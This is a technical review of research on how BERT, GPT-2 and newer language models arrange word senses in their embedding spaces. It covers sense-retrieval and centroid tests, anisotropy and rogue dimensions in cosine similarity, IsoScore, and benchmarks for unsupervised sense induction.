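A program can score well on most tests by getting the common senses right. In *BERT Has Uncommon Sense*, Gessler and Schneider (2021) tested rare senses separately. They took one occurrence of a word as a query, ranked labelled occurrences of the same word by cosine similarity to it, and counted how many of the top 50 had the same sense. Most of their data came from OntoNotes, a corpus whose makers merged WordNet's senses until annotators agreed well enough on the labels.

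One query was "pull" in a sentence about the pressure to "pull off another million before lunch". Only 5 of the 78 labelled occurrences of "pull" have this sense. BERT's vectors ranked these five 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 41st.

Gessler and Schneider scored each ranking by calculating the share of correct results among the first one, the first two, and so on up to the first 50, then averaging the 50 shares. The "pull" ranking gets 21%. With only five correct answers to find, a perfect ranking would get 32%, and a random one would average about 6%. Scores for rare senses should therefore be compared with the best possible score as well as with chance.

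The table gives average scores for words with fewer than 500 labelled occurrences. A rare sense here is one that accounts for less than a quarter of a word's occurrences.

| Ranking | Rare senses | Other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 11.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-2 | 18.3 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 32.9 | 78.4 |
| BERT | 41.6 | 81.9 |
| Best possible | 82.0 | 93.9 |

BERT's vectors group rare senses far better than chance, but they get less than halfway from chance to a perfect ranking. RoBERTa has the same architecture and was trained on about ten times as much text. It does better than BERT on general language benchmarks but scores lower here, so a better model doesn't necessarily have a space better organised by sense.

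GPT-2's score needs more careful interpretation because GPT-2 is a decoder. Its vector for "pull" can't reflect the "off" that comes next, which is the main clue to the sense in a phrase like "pull off". Gessler and Schneider also used only the last layer of each model. The result shows that a decoder's last-layer vector for a word is a poor guide to a rare sense, but GPT-2 may still represent the sense by the end of the sentence.

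Two uses of a word can also be close together partly because their wording is similar. For "I was on about 20", said of pills, the four nearest neighbours all had the same sense of "on", a sense that accounts for 14 of the word's 1,728 occurrences. The three nearest all contained the words "I was on". Uses with the same sense in a different construction, such as "high on drugs", were not among the 50 nearest.

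### The centroid test on newer encoders

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, repeated the centroid test on BERT and three later encoders without training any of them for the task. They removed words with only one sense and senses with too few examples to give a reliable centroid. They computed the centroids from 80% of the labelled occurrences and tested them on the rest.

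With at least ten examples per sense, BERT's best layer scored 69.7 on SemCor. The best encoder, DeBERTa-v3, reached 71.5 at layer 8 but only 55.6 at its last layer, so testing only the last layer would badly underestimate it. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 71.1 from 2019 because the words and test texts are different. Within the study, the newer encoders made little difference, since all four scored within about two points of one another at their best layers.

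The choice of dictionary made a much larger difference. When Teglia and colleagues ran the same procedure on examples labelled with senses from the *Oxford Dictionary of English*, BERT's best layer rose to 89.6 and DeBERTa-v3's to 91.4. The models were identical, so the 20 extra points must come from differences in the data, namely how finely each dictionary divides a word, how common each sense is, and how alike its examples are. How well a sense can be read from a word's position therefore depends on which senses are being distinguished. In earlier work by Proietti and others, which Teglia and colleagues mention, encoders distinguished unrelated meanings of a word with up to 95% accuracy.

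### Disambiguation in 2026

The best recent results from word vectors come from models trained specifically to identify word senses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) built a system from two copies of ModernBERT, a recent encoder. One copy produces a vector for the word in its context, and the other produces a vector for each of the word's WordNet definitions. The system then chooses the definition whose vector has the highest dot product with the word's vector. It scored 83.6 on the test collection that Coenen and colleagues had used, 12.5 points above their centroid method.

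Training rearranged the vectors, so this result is only weak evidence of how an encoder arranges senses on its own. It does show that a single vector per occurrence can hold most of the information required for the task. The word's own vector also matters, since accuracy fell by about nine points when Philippov and colleagues replaced it with a vector for the whole text.

Large decoder models do better still when a researcher asks them directly for a word's sense. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) found that leading models such as GPT-4o had caught up with specialised systems, and by 2026 the leading models were well ahead. Philippov and colleagues showed each model a marked word in context and listed its WordNet definitions as multiple-choice options. GPT-5.5 got 95.6% right, and the best models from Anthropic and Google scored within a percentage point of that. Older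 trained systems scored between 80% and 85% on the same items, and always choosing the most common sense scored 61.6%. Shuffling the order of the definitions hardly changed the leading models' scores.

Much of the recent rise comes from better labels. The same GPT-5.5 answers were 85.4% right when scored against the original labels and 91.8% right against labels that other researchers had corrected in 2022. Philippov and colleagues made the final corrections with three lexicographers. The lexicographers reviewed only labels that conflicted with a panel of models' answers, which favours the models somewhat. But they worked independently, and a label changed only if at least two of them chose the same new sense.

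GPT-5.5 chose a different sense from SemCor's annotators for 21% of the corpus's 226,036 labels, and for 30% of the verbs. Philippov and colleagues don't treat every disagreement as an error in SemCor. But when they retrained three older systems on the new labels, scores on the standard tests rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points, even when scored against the original human answers. The 2019 centroids were averages based on the old labels, so some of their apparent mistakes probably came from the labels.

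Some sense distinctions may have no right answer for an arrangement of points to match, because experts don't draw them consistently. On the 363 disputed items, all three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense only 35.5% of the time. After Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, agreement rose to 63.1%.

### Decoders: right answers and unclear positions

A correct multiple-choice answer doesn't show where a model's vectors lie. The model has processed the whole sentence and every definition by the time it answers, and the information it uses could be in the vectors of many words. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) cites work by Capone and others, who asked decoder models to rate how similar two uses of a word were. The ratings agreed moderately well with people's, but only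 weakly with the similarity of the models' own embeddings.

Scott and colleagues measured the vectors directly in GPT-2, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave each model pairs of sentences that use a word in two senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and the device. The word's two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again in the late ones, while the models' next-word predictions differed most at the very end. The late narrowing of the gap between vectors may be another reason for GPT-2's poor last-layer score on rare senses. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, had already found that the best layer for separating senses depends on the model family.

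Some of the distance between these pairs may be unrelated to sense. One of the sentences Scott and colleagues used is "The bank of the river was muddy", where the clue comes after "bank" and so cannot affect a decoder's vector for that word. They also measured distances between pairs instead of assigning occurrences to dictionary senses, so they report no decoder score to compare with BERT's 71.1.

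### Regions without gaps

There is good evidence that, in encoders, each sense of a word has its own region. Both the nearest sense centroid and the nearest neighbours predict a word's sense better than guessing its most common sense does, by a large margin when there are enough examples. Changing the context moves the word in the expected direction. The regions overlap, especially for fine distinctions between senses, and other features of the sentence also affect a word's position.

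None of these tests measures whether a gap separates the senses. Suppose ten occurrences of "bank" lie at positions 1 to 10 along a line, with the five financial uses first and the five river uses after them. The centroids are at 3 and 8, and the boundary halfway between them is at 5.5, so the centroid test classifies all ten correctly. But the occurrences are evenly spaced, so an algorithm that searches for gaps would not find one between the two senses.

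Researchers may therefore be able to recover a word's senses with labels but fail to do so without them. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) tested methods for recovering senses on a sample of SemCor that included words with only one sense. No method that worked without labels did better than putting all of a word's occurrences into a single group.

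## Why unrelated words can look alike: cosine similarity and the narrow cone

The sense tests on BERT mostly compare vectors by cosine similarity. But a high cosine between two uses of "bank" means little if "bank" and "giraffe" score just as high. Ethayarajh (2019) checked this in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* by computing the cosine between randomly chosen words from different sentences. In GPT-2's last layer, the average was close to 1.

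If a layer's vectors pointed in all directions equally often, the average cosine similarity between pairs of them would be 0, and the layer would be isotropic. An average well above 0 is the usual sign of anisotropy, where vectors point in some directions much more often than others. Researchers often picture this as a narrow cone, with every vector leaving the origin (the point where all coordinates are 0) at a small angle to the rest. They have since argued about whether the cone is a real feature of the models or a side effect of using cosine.

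### Three measures and a baseline

Ethayarajh wanted to know whether a model has a short, fixed list of vectors for each word, perhaps one per sense, or produces a new vector for every context. The test sentences came from a collection in which many words appear in different contexts. "Dog", for example, appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. Ethayarajh ran the sentences through ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2, kept the words that appeared in at least five contexts, and calculated three measures for each layer.

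Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's occurrences. For a word w with n occurrences, whose vectors are x₁ to xₙ:

SelfSim(w) = Σⱼ Σₖ cos(xⱼ, xₖ) / (n² − n)

The sums cover every pair of different occurrences. A static embedding would score 1, and the more a model adapts the word to its context, the lower the score.

Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine between the words of a sentence and the sentence's centroid. For a sentence s with n words and centroid c:

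IntraSim(s) = Σᵢ cos(c, xᵢ) / n

Maximum explainable variance is meant to show how well one static vector could replace all of a word's contextual ones. It uses the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of a table that has one row per occurrence:

MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

The denominator is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. The numerator is the largest part of that sum that lies along any single line through the origin.

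If random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 is low. The word's own occurrences are then less alike than random words are, so context has changed its vector a great deal. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline from each measure. For the two similarity measures, the baseline is the average cosine similarity between random words in the same layer. For maximum explainable variance, it is the score for a random set of words.

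### Results for ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

The average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words was above 0 in almost every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The exception was ELMo's input layer, which builds each vector from the word's spelling alone. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then rose steeply. In BERT, it mostly rose with depth but was much lower in the last layer than in the one before it.

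In all three models, the vectors for different occurrences of the same word became less alike in higher layers. By GPT-2's last layer, they were barely more alike than the vectors for random words.

The models differed more in how they represented words from the same sentence. In higher layers, these words became more alike in ELMo and less alike in BERT, while in GPT-2 they scored about the same as random words. However, the score compares each word with its sentence's centroid, an average that includes the word itself, while the baseline compares random words with each other. This difference raises the score even when the words are unrelated. For example, ten equally long vectors at right angles to one another have a cosine of 0 with each other but 0.32 with their centroid. The adjusted scores for ELMo and BERT, which were above 0.20 in all but one layer, are therefore weak evidence that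 words in a sentence resemble each other more than random words do.

### Does each sense have one vector?

Ethayarajh rejected the idea that models store a fixed list of vectors for each word, one per sense, for two reasons. First, a static vector explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors, in every layer of every model tested. Second, the words that varied most were stopwords such as "the", "and", "of" and "to", which Ethayarajh treats as having few senses. If models stored one vector per sense, these words should vary least.

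The stopword result is the better evidence, although dictionaries list many uses of "of" and "to". Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) offer a possible explanation for it in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*. They found that the vectors for "the" and "of" reflect the structure of the surrounding sentence, which can vary endlessly without changing what those words mean.

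The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the formula. Ten equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair have a maximum explainable variance of 0.55. When a word's vectors are equally long, this score can't be lower than the word's unadjusted self-similarity. Yet Ethayarajh reports unadjusted scores below 5% for BERT, even though the average cosine between random words is above 0.05 in most of its layers. Perhaps the software subtracted the mean vector first, as PCA does. If so, the figure describes how a word's vectors vary around their mean, and the mean might still be a good static replacement for them.

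Another of Ethayarajh's results suggests that a word's occurrences do have a lot in common. He took the main direction of each word's vectors in BERT's first layer and used it as a static embedding. These embeddings correlated at 0.32 with human ratings on SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, compared with 0.24 for FastText and 0.19 for GloVe, which were both built as static embeddings.

The evidence rules out a list of senses in which every use of a sense has an identical vector. It is consistent with sense regions, where the vectors for a sense vary but stay in the same part of the space.

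### One coordinate out of 768

A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to work out where the high similarities come from. For vectors a and b, the contribution of coordinate i is

aᵢ × bᵢ / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose "cat" is (10, 1, 0), "piano" is (10, 0, 1) and "kitten" is (1, 1, 0). The dot product of "cat" and "piano" is 100, and both vectors have length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first coordinate, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. "Cat" and "kitten" have a cosine of only 0.77, but their vectors are identical without the first coordinate.

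Timkey and van Schijndel call such a coordinate a rogue dimension. They looked for them in four transformers with 768 numbers per vector, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also deleted the coordinate that contributed most and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The last column of the table shows the share of variance in the old cosines that the new ones explained; 100% means the coordinate made no difference to which pairs scored high or low.

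| Model and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Variance in cosine explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 4.6% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 2.8% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% |

A coordinate that is large but nearly constant pushes every cosine towards 1 without much effect on which pairs score highest. GPT-2's largest coordinate is mostly like this, although cosines computed without the top three coordinates explain only 23% of the variance in the original cosines. In BERT's layer 11, deleting just one of the 768 coordinates leaves 4.6% of the variance explained, so the pairs that look most alike are largely different after the deletion. Euclidean distance has a similar problem.

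The rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops, to the first token of a text, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. In the last layer, three coordinates account for 97% of the average cosine. Gessler and Schneider ranked vectors from that layer by cosine, so this may be one more reason for GPT-2's poor results on rare senses.

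The effect on sense tests is probably smaller than the 4.6% figure suggests, because those tests compare one occurrence of a word such as "bank" with another, never with a full stop. Timkey and van Schijndel did not repeat the deletion test on same-word pairs.

They also tested whether the models rely on these rogue dimensions, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity. They set one coordinate at a time to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing a rogue dimension had almost no effect on the predictions. The gap between influence on cosine similarity and influence on predictions was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than an ordinary coordinate did, but not as much as their influence on cosine similarity would suggest.

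### Correcting the measure

The simplest correction is standardisation. For each coordinate, one calculates the average μ and the standard deviation σ over a large sample of tokens, then replaces each value x with

z = (x − μ) / σ

Every coordinate then has an average of 0 and the same spread, so none can dominate through size alone. Applying this to the invented vectors, with the three words as the whole sample, puts "kitten" closer to "cat" than "piano" is:

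| Pair | All coordinates | Without the first | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" and "piano" | 0.99 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "cat" and "kitten" | 0.77 | 1 | 0 |

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardising the vectors brings cosine similarity closer to human judgements. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, then compared the cosines of 4,577 word pairs with people's similarity ratings. Standardising improved the agreement in nearly every layer of every model, but not in BERT's early layers.

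Standardisation changed the results most in the late layers. Other researchers had found that these layers agree poorly with human ratings, and had concluded that they specialise in the training task at the expense of general word meaning. After standardisation, the late layers did about as well as the middle ones, or better. This is good evidence that distance reflects similarity of meaning once the measure is corrected. Because the test used averaged vectors, it provides little evidence about differences between uses of the same word.

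Other corrections worked less reliably. Subtracting the mean vector was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. The all-but-the-top method subtracts the mean, then uses PCA to find and remove the few directions with the most variance. It usually helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the result depended heavily on how many directions the researchers removed. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardising did.

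Rajaee and Pilehvar developed a local version of all-but-the-top. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centroids, and then removed the dominant directions of each group separately. The table shows the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the models' similarity scores for pairs of sentences and human ratings on one standard test.

| Model | Original | Same directions removed everywhere | Directions removed group by group |
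|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.8 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| BERT | 47.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa | 56.0 | 70.1 | 71.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the simpler method, especially for BERT. The vectors already contained the information about meaning, but a few strong directions dominated the cosine similarity and obscured it.

### Which of the 2019 findings survive

Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated part of Ethayarajh's study, once with all coordinates and once without the five that contribute most to cosine. With all coordinates, they again found high cosines between random words, including in RoBERTa and XLNet, which Ethayarajh had not tested. Removing the five changed the results considerably.

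| Finding in 2019 | After deleting five coordinates |
|---|---|
| Random words have high cosines | The average is never above 0.25 in any layer |
| In GPT-2's last layer, a word's occurrences are hardly more alike than random words | A word's occurrences are clearly more alike than random words in every layer |
| In higher layers, words in the same sentence become less alike in BERT and stay near the random baseline in GPT-2 | Similarity within a sentence rises steadily through the layers, and the models behave much more alike |

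The extreme dependence on context that Ethayarajh saw in GPT-2 therefore came mostly from the measure. The vectors keep much of the information about which word they stand for, even in the last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel did not retest ELMo, the stopwords or the 5% figure.

### Is there a cone?

Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy comes from cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates and is not a property of the whole space. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) objected in *IsoScore* that the average cosine doesn't measure isotropy at all.

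In statistics, a cloud of points is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, wherever its centre is. A round cloud far from the origin has an average cosine near 1 between its points, because they lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. A thin line of points centred on the origin has an average cosine of about 0, even though it varies in only one direction.

IsoScore measures the spread of the variance directly. It uses PCA to find the variances v₁ to vₙ along n directions at right angles to one another. Its definition has several steps, but the algebra simplifies to

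k = (v₁ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + … + vₙ²)

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

Here k is roughly the number of dimensions the points spread across. In two dimensions with variances of 3 and 1, k is 16/10, or 1.6, and the IsoScore is 0.6. Points with equal variances score 1, and points on a straight line score 0.

Rudman and colleagues found scores below 0.18 in every layer of BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A score of 0.18 corresponds to about 139 of the 768 dimensions. The later layers did not score much lower than the earlier ones, which contradicts the pattern cosine had suggested. By this definition the embeddings are very anisotropic, but they don't have to form a cone.

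A low IsoScore can also come from a single rogue dimension. If 767 directions have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 10,000, k is only 1.16 and the score is almost 0, even though the points vary in all 768 directions. Rudman and colleagues' results are good evidence that the variance is uneven, but they don't show that the low-variance directions are unimportant.

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reconcile the cone with the models' success. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the space, and argued that isotropy exists locally. Several round clusters on the same side of the origin would look like a cone when measured together.

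Rajaee and Pilehvar found partial support for this. They divided the embeddings into 20 groups with k-means and subtracted each group's centroid from its members. Their isotropy score, which differs from IsoScore but also uses 1 for perfect isotropy, rose from nearly 0 to 0.26 for BERT and 0.60 for RoBERTa. They describe both spaces as almost isotropic after this step, which overstates the result for BERT. GPT-2's score stayed at practically 0, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had reported.

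Rajaee and Pilehvar suspect that the disagreement comes from Cai and colleagues' use of cosine. GPT-2's centred vectors lie around a line, which makes the average cosine close to 0 even though the vectors are far from evenly spread. Because k-means returns 20 groups from any data, their own experiment can't show that the groups are separate. The groups also contain many different words, so they provide little evidence about whether the senses of one word form clusters.

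### Whether isotropy rules out clusters

Making a space isotropic might destroy any well-separated clusters it contains. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that the two properties are incompatible. A high silhouette score requires short distances within groups, whereas a high IsoScore, in their derivation, requires long distances between all points. Both scores can then reach their maximum only if every point is its own group.

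This claim is too strong as a general rule. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square have a silhouette score close to 1, and their IsoScore is also 1 because their variance is the same in every direction. The derivation does not cover such cases because it omits the denominator of a cosine, a simplification that Mickus and Attieh acknowledge.

Clustering and isotropy still conflict when a space has many dimensions and few clusters. The centroids of c clusters span at most c − 1 dimensions. If a word has three senses and each forms a tight cluster, nearly all the variance lies in two dimensions out of 768, so the word's vectors can't be isotropic.

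Mickus and Attieh also tested the idea on real embeddings. They adjusted the vectors directly to help a simple classifier with four tasks, such as telling positive texts from negative ones. Over 1,000 steps, the silhouette score rose as the IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Training a classifier pushes groups apart by design, so the experiment confirms that forming clusters can reduce isotropy. However, anisotropy does not imply clusters, because an evenly spaced line of points is completely anisotropic and has none.

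Their argument may explain why corrections for anisotropy help with some tasks and not others. The clearest gains are on graded judgements, such as how similar two words are, where a gap between clusters would cause a sudden jump in the scores. Clusters are useful for sorting items into classes, so a correction that removes them could make the results worse. A researcher who standardises vectors before looking for sense clusters should therefore report results with and without standardisation.

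### Larger and newer decoders

For several years, many researchers assumed that all transformers were anisotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found a counterexample in Pythia, a family of decoders built for research. They used a shortcut that gives the average cosine over all pairs of n vectors without computing each pair. After scaling every vector to length 1, one adds them all up and measures the length S of the sum:

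average cosine = (S² − n) / (n² − n)

In the last layer of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the average cosine was 0.14 between all tokens and 0.50 between occurrences of the same token. A cosine of 0.50 between two uses of a word is therefore informative in that layer, but in GPT-2's last layer it would be far below the average for unrelated words.

The average cosine was high in the same model's middle layers and dropped sharply at the end. Pythia's smallest model, by contrast, finished training with an anisotropic last layer. One possible cause is that Pythia has separate tables for reading tokens in and for predicting them, while many models use one for both. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-NeoX-20B also has separate tables and is clearly less isotropic than the large Pythia models.

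Machina and Mercer found no link between isotropy and outlier dimensions. That seems to contradict Timkey and van Schijndel, but the two pairs defined outliers differently. Machina and Mercer looked for unusual values in the learned settings that rescale the final layer, while Timkey and van Schijndel measured each coordinate's contribution to cosine.

High average cosines are common in other decoders too. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 decoders from five families. In the layer where each model's vectors for different languages overlap most, the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the models.

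They also counted how many principal components it takes to cover 98% of the variance. The table gives both figures for that layer in five of the models.

| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same average cosine similarity, but one has almost all its variance in two directions, while the other spreads it over thousands. This supports Rudman and colleagues' warning that average cosine similarity doesn't measure how evenly a model uses its space.

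Massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the first token of a text, may contribute to the extreme cases. Ning and colleagues found very long first-token vectors in LLaMa that fit this description. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) proposes using massive activations to control large language models.

The directions with the most variance can also be the least informative. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a vector came from. In layers of Qwen3 where two components cover 98% of the variance, a probe given only those two components did no better than chance, while a probe given everything else was right 96% to 99% of the time. A two-dimensional PCA plot of such a layer would therefore show nearly all the variance without showing which language each vector came from.

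Anisotropy does not appear to make the models perform worse. Holmström and colleagues trained models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 did best, although they were among the most anisotropic models in the comparison.

Neighbourhoods can also remain intact when the average cosine is high. One measure in the comparison depends on how often a token's five nearest neighbours, by cosine, come from other languages. Subtracting the mean vector changed this measure by only 0.003 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But subtracting the mean leaves high-variance coordinates in place, and a measure of how languages mix doesn't show whether the neighbours share a meaning.

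## Whether senses form separate clusters or a continuous spread

Two groups of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary divides them without error, but they need not form separate clusters. For example, a single round cloud of points might be densest in the middle and thin out evenly in every direction. If the points are coloured red on one side of a straight line through the centre and blue on the other, the colours are linearly separable and each has its own region. But the cloud contains no clusters, because the boundary runs through its densest part rather than through a gap.

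A program can find this line from the two colours' centroids if it is given the colours, but not otherwise, because a line through the centre at any other angle would divide the cloud just as well. In 768 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction, the average squared distance would be about 1,534.7 between points of the same colour and 1,537.3 between points of different colours. The silhouette score would be below 0.001, even though the colours are perfectly separable.

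BERT's good scores on the centroid and nearest-neighbour tests are therefore consistent with either separate clusters or a continuous spread. The gaps in the 2019 plots aren't enough to determine which is correct, because t-SNE and UMAP can exaggerate gaps.

### Testing BERT with and without labels

Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, ran both kinds of test on vectors from BERT's last layer, using SemCor's sense labels. For the test with labels, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two most common senses of a word. A flat boundary in 768 dimensions can divide almost any 769 points into any two groups, so a classifier could separate its training examples even if the vectors did not reflect sense. They therefore reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions or fewer with PCA and scored the classifier on occurrences it had not trained on.

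| Dimensions kept | Share of variance kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 74% |
| 20 | 44% | 80% |
| 30 | 54% | 82% |
| 50 | 70% | 87% |
| 75 | 79% | 83% |
| 100 | 85% | 89% |

These averages cover only three words, "was", "one" and "is", which have plenty of examples in SemCor. Their senses may differ in grammar as much as in meaning. Yenicelik and colleagues also duplicated examples of the rarer sense to balance the two senses, which can inflate accuracy if copies of one example end up in both the training and test data. However, they report similar results for other words, and the finding agrees with the centroid tests.

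For the test without labels, Yenicelik and colleagues chose five clustering algorithms that don't need the number of clusters set in advance. They tuned the algorithms on six words, including "thought" and "pizza", and tested them on six others: "run", "round", "down", "bank", "key" and "arms". With default settings, none of the algorithms found distinct clusters. They conclude that the sense regions pass seamlessly into one another. The result with default settings is weak evidence for this on its own. DBSCAN, one of the five algorithms, joins points that lie within a fixed radius of each other, and its default radius may be wrong for the scale of BERT's vectors.

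They then tried 300 combinations of settings to see how closely the clusters could be made to match WordNet's senses. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of occurrences:

ARI = (pairs together in both groupings − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

Suppose "bank" occurs ten times, eight times in the financial sense and twice in the river sense. Of the 45 possible pairs, 29 share a sense. An algorithm splits the financial uses into two groups of four and puts the two river uses in a third group. These groups contain 13 pairs, all of which share a sense. By chance, the expected number of same-sense pairs would be 29 × 13 / 45, or 8.4. The adjusted Rand index uses the average of 29 and 13, which is 21, as the maximum. The index is therefore (13 − 8.4) / (21 − 8.4), or 0.37. A perfect match scores 1, and a random grouping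 scores about 0.

The best algorithm was a modified version of Chinese Whispers, which links occurrences with unusually high cosine similarity and then passes group labels along the links. It scored 0.457, and the other four scored between 0.170 and 0.316. Yenicelik and colleagues required at least 0.7 to call the overlap significant. Because 0.457 is the highest score from the whole search, it is an optimistic estimate of the overlap. However, they tested only the last layer, and Scott and colleagues warn that distances in late layers can understate how well a model distinguishes senses.

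For "arms", the best algorithm put weapons in one group but split the remaining uses into several groups that a dictionary doesn't distinguish. Typical sentences described a woman sliding her handcuffed arms round to her front, a woman sweeping a man up into her arms, and the robotic arms of a spacecraft. Yenicelik and colleagues describe the three groups as scared, loving and confident, and conclude that sentiment shapes the space along with sense. However, they judged the sentiment by reading the sentences rather than measuring it, and the robotic arms suggest that topic could explain the split equally well.

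### Recovering senses from ordinary text

Word sense induction is the task of grouping a word's occurrences by sense without labels or a list of senses. It is useful for languages without sense-labelled text and for tracking how words change meaning. The standard benchmarks consist mostly of ambiguous words, so a program never has to work out whether a word needs dividing. Mosolova and colleagues therefore built a test from SemCor that keeps the natural mix of ambiguous and unambiguous words. Its development set has 15,308 occurrences of 1,271 nouns, verbs and adjectives, which average 1.94 senses each.

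They scored the results with B-cubed, which works one occurrence at a time. An occurrence's precision is the share of its group that has the same sense, counting itself. Its recall is the share of all occurrences with that sense that are in its group. The program averages each over all occurrences and combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table applies both measures to the ten occurrences of "bank".

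| Grouping | Precision | Recall | B-cubed F | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0.68 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Financial uses split into two groups of four, river uses apart | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Financial uses together, river uses apart | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B-cubed gives a lower score to a grouping that splits the more common sense of a word in two than to one that misses the rare sense. The adjusted Rand index ranks these two groupings in the opposite order. A program that splits "arms" by mood would therefore lose many points on B-cubed, while one that leaves all the uses in a single group would score well.

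Doing nothing turned out to be hard to beat. These are the B-cubed scores on the development data, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| All of a word's occurrences in one group | 73.6 |
| PolyLM | 73.0 |
| Clustering BERT-large's embeddings | 71.1 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 66.9 |
| Asking Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 64.2 |
| Asking Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 59.7 |
| Every occurrence in its own group | 24.1 |

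PolyLM learns several vectors for each word during training, one for each possible sense. GPT-4o and the two Llama models received a list of sentences containing a word and had to give each sentence a sense label. The Llama models tended to lose track after about 300 sentences. These models are far behind the ones that now choose dictionary senses almost perfectly, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The scores also come from written answers, so they provide no evidence about the positions of vectors.

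Verbs, which have the most senses, were a partial exception. Clustering BERT-large's embeddings scored 65.8 on verbs, against 65.7 for a single group. The outcome also depends on the measure. On normalised mutual information, which reflects how well an occurrence's group predicts its sense, PolyLM scored 33.6 and the single group scored 28.1. Mosolova and colleagues prefer B-cubed because splitting one sense into several groups that contain only that sense can raise normalised mutual information. But the difference suggests that the groups carry information about senses and that their main fault is that there are too many of them.

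Part of the difficulty is that many words in the sample occur too few times to reveal a gap between groups. Adding up to 150 unlabelled sentences per word from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, raised the score for BERT-large from 71.1 to 73.6, which matched the score for keeping all of a word's uses in one group. On separate test data, this method scored 74.0 and the single group 74.4. Another difficulty is deciding when to keep a word's uses in one group, because programs often choose the number of groups with the highest silhouette score, which is undefined for a single group.

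Methods that used Wiktionary, the free online dictionary, did beat the single group. The best one retrained BERT to bring examples of the same Wiktionary sense closer together, forced those examples into the same group, and set the number of groups to the number of senses listed. It scored 76.0 on the test data, 1.6 points more than the single group. That gain is small for a method that uses a whole dictionary, and because BERT was retrained, the result no longer describes the space it learned on its own.

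### Whether the dictionary is the right standard

Clusters that differ from WordNet's senses may not be wrong. Kilgarriff (1997) argues in *I don't believe in word senses* that dictionary senses are also the product of clustering. A lexicographer collects examples of a word from real texts and groups those with similar patterns and meanings. How finely to divide them depends on what the dictionary is for, and in Kilgarriff's view there are no word senses without some purpose.

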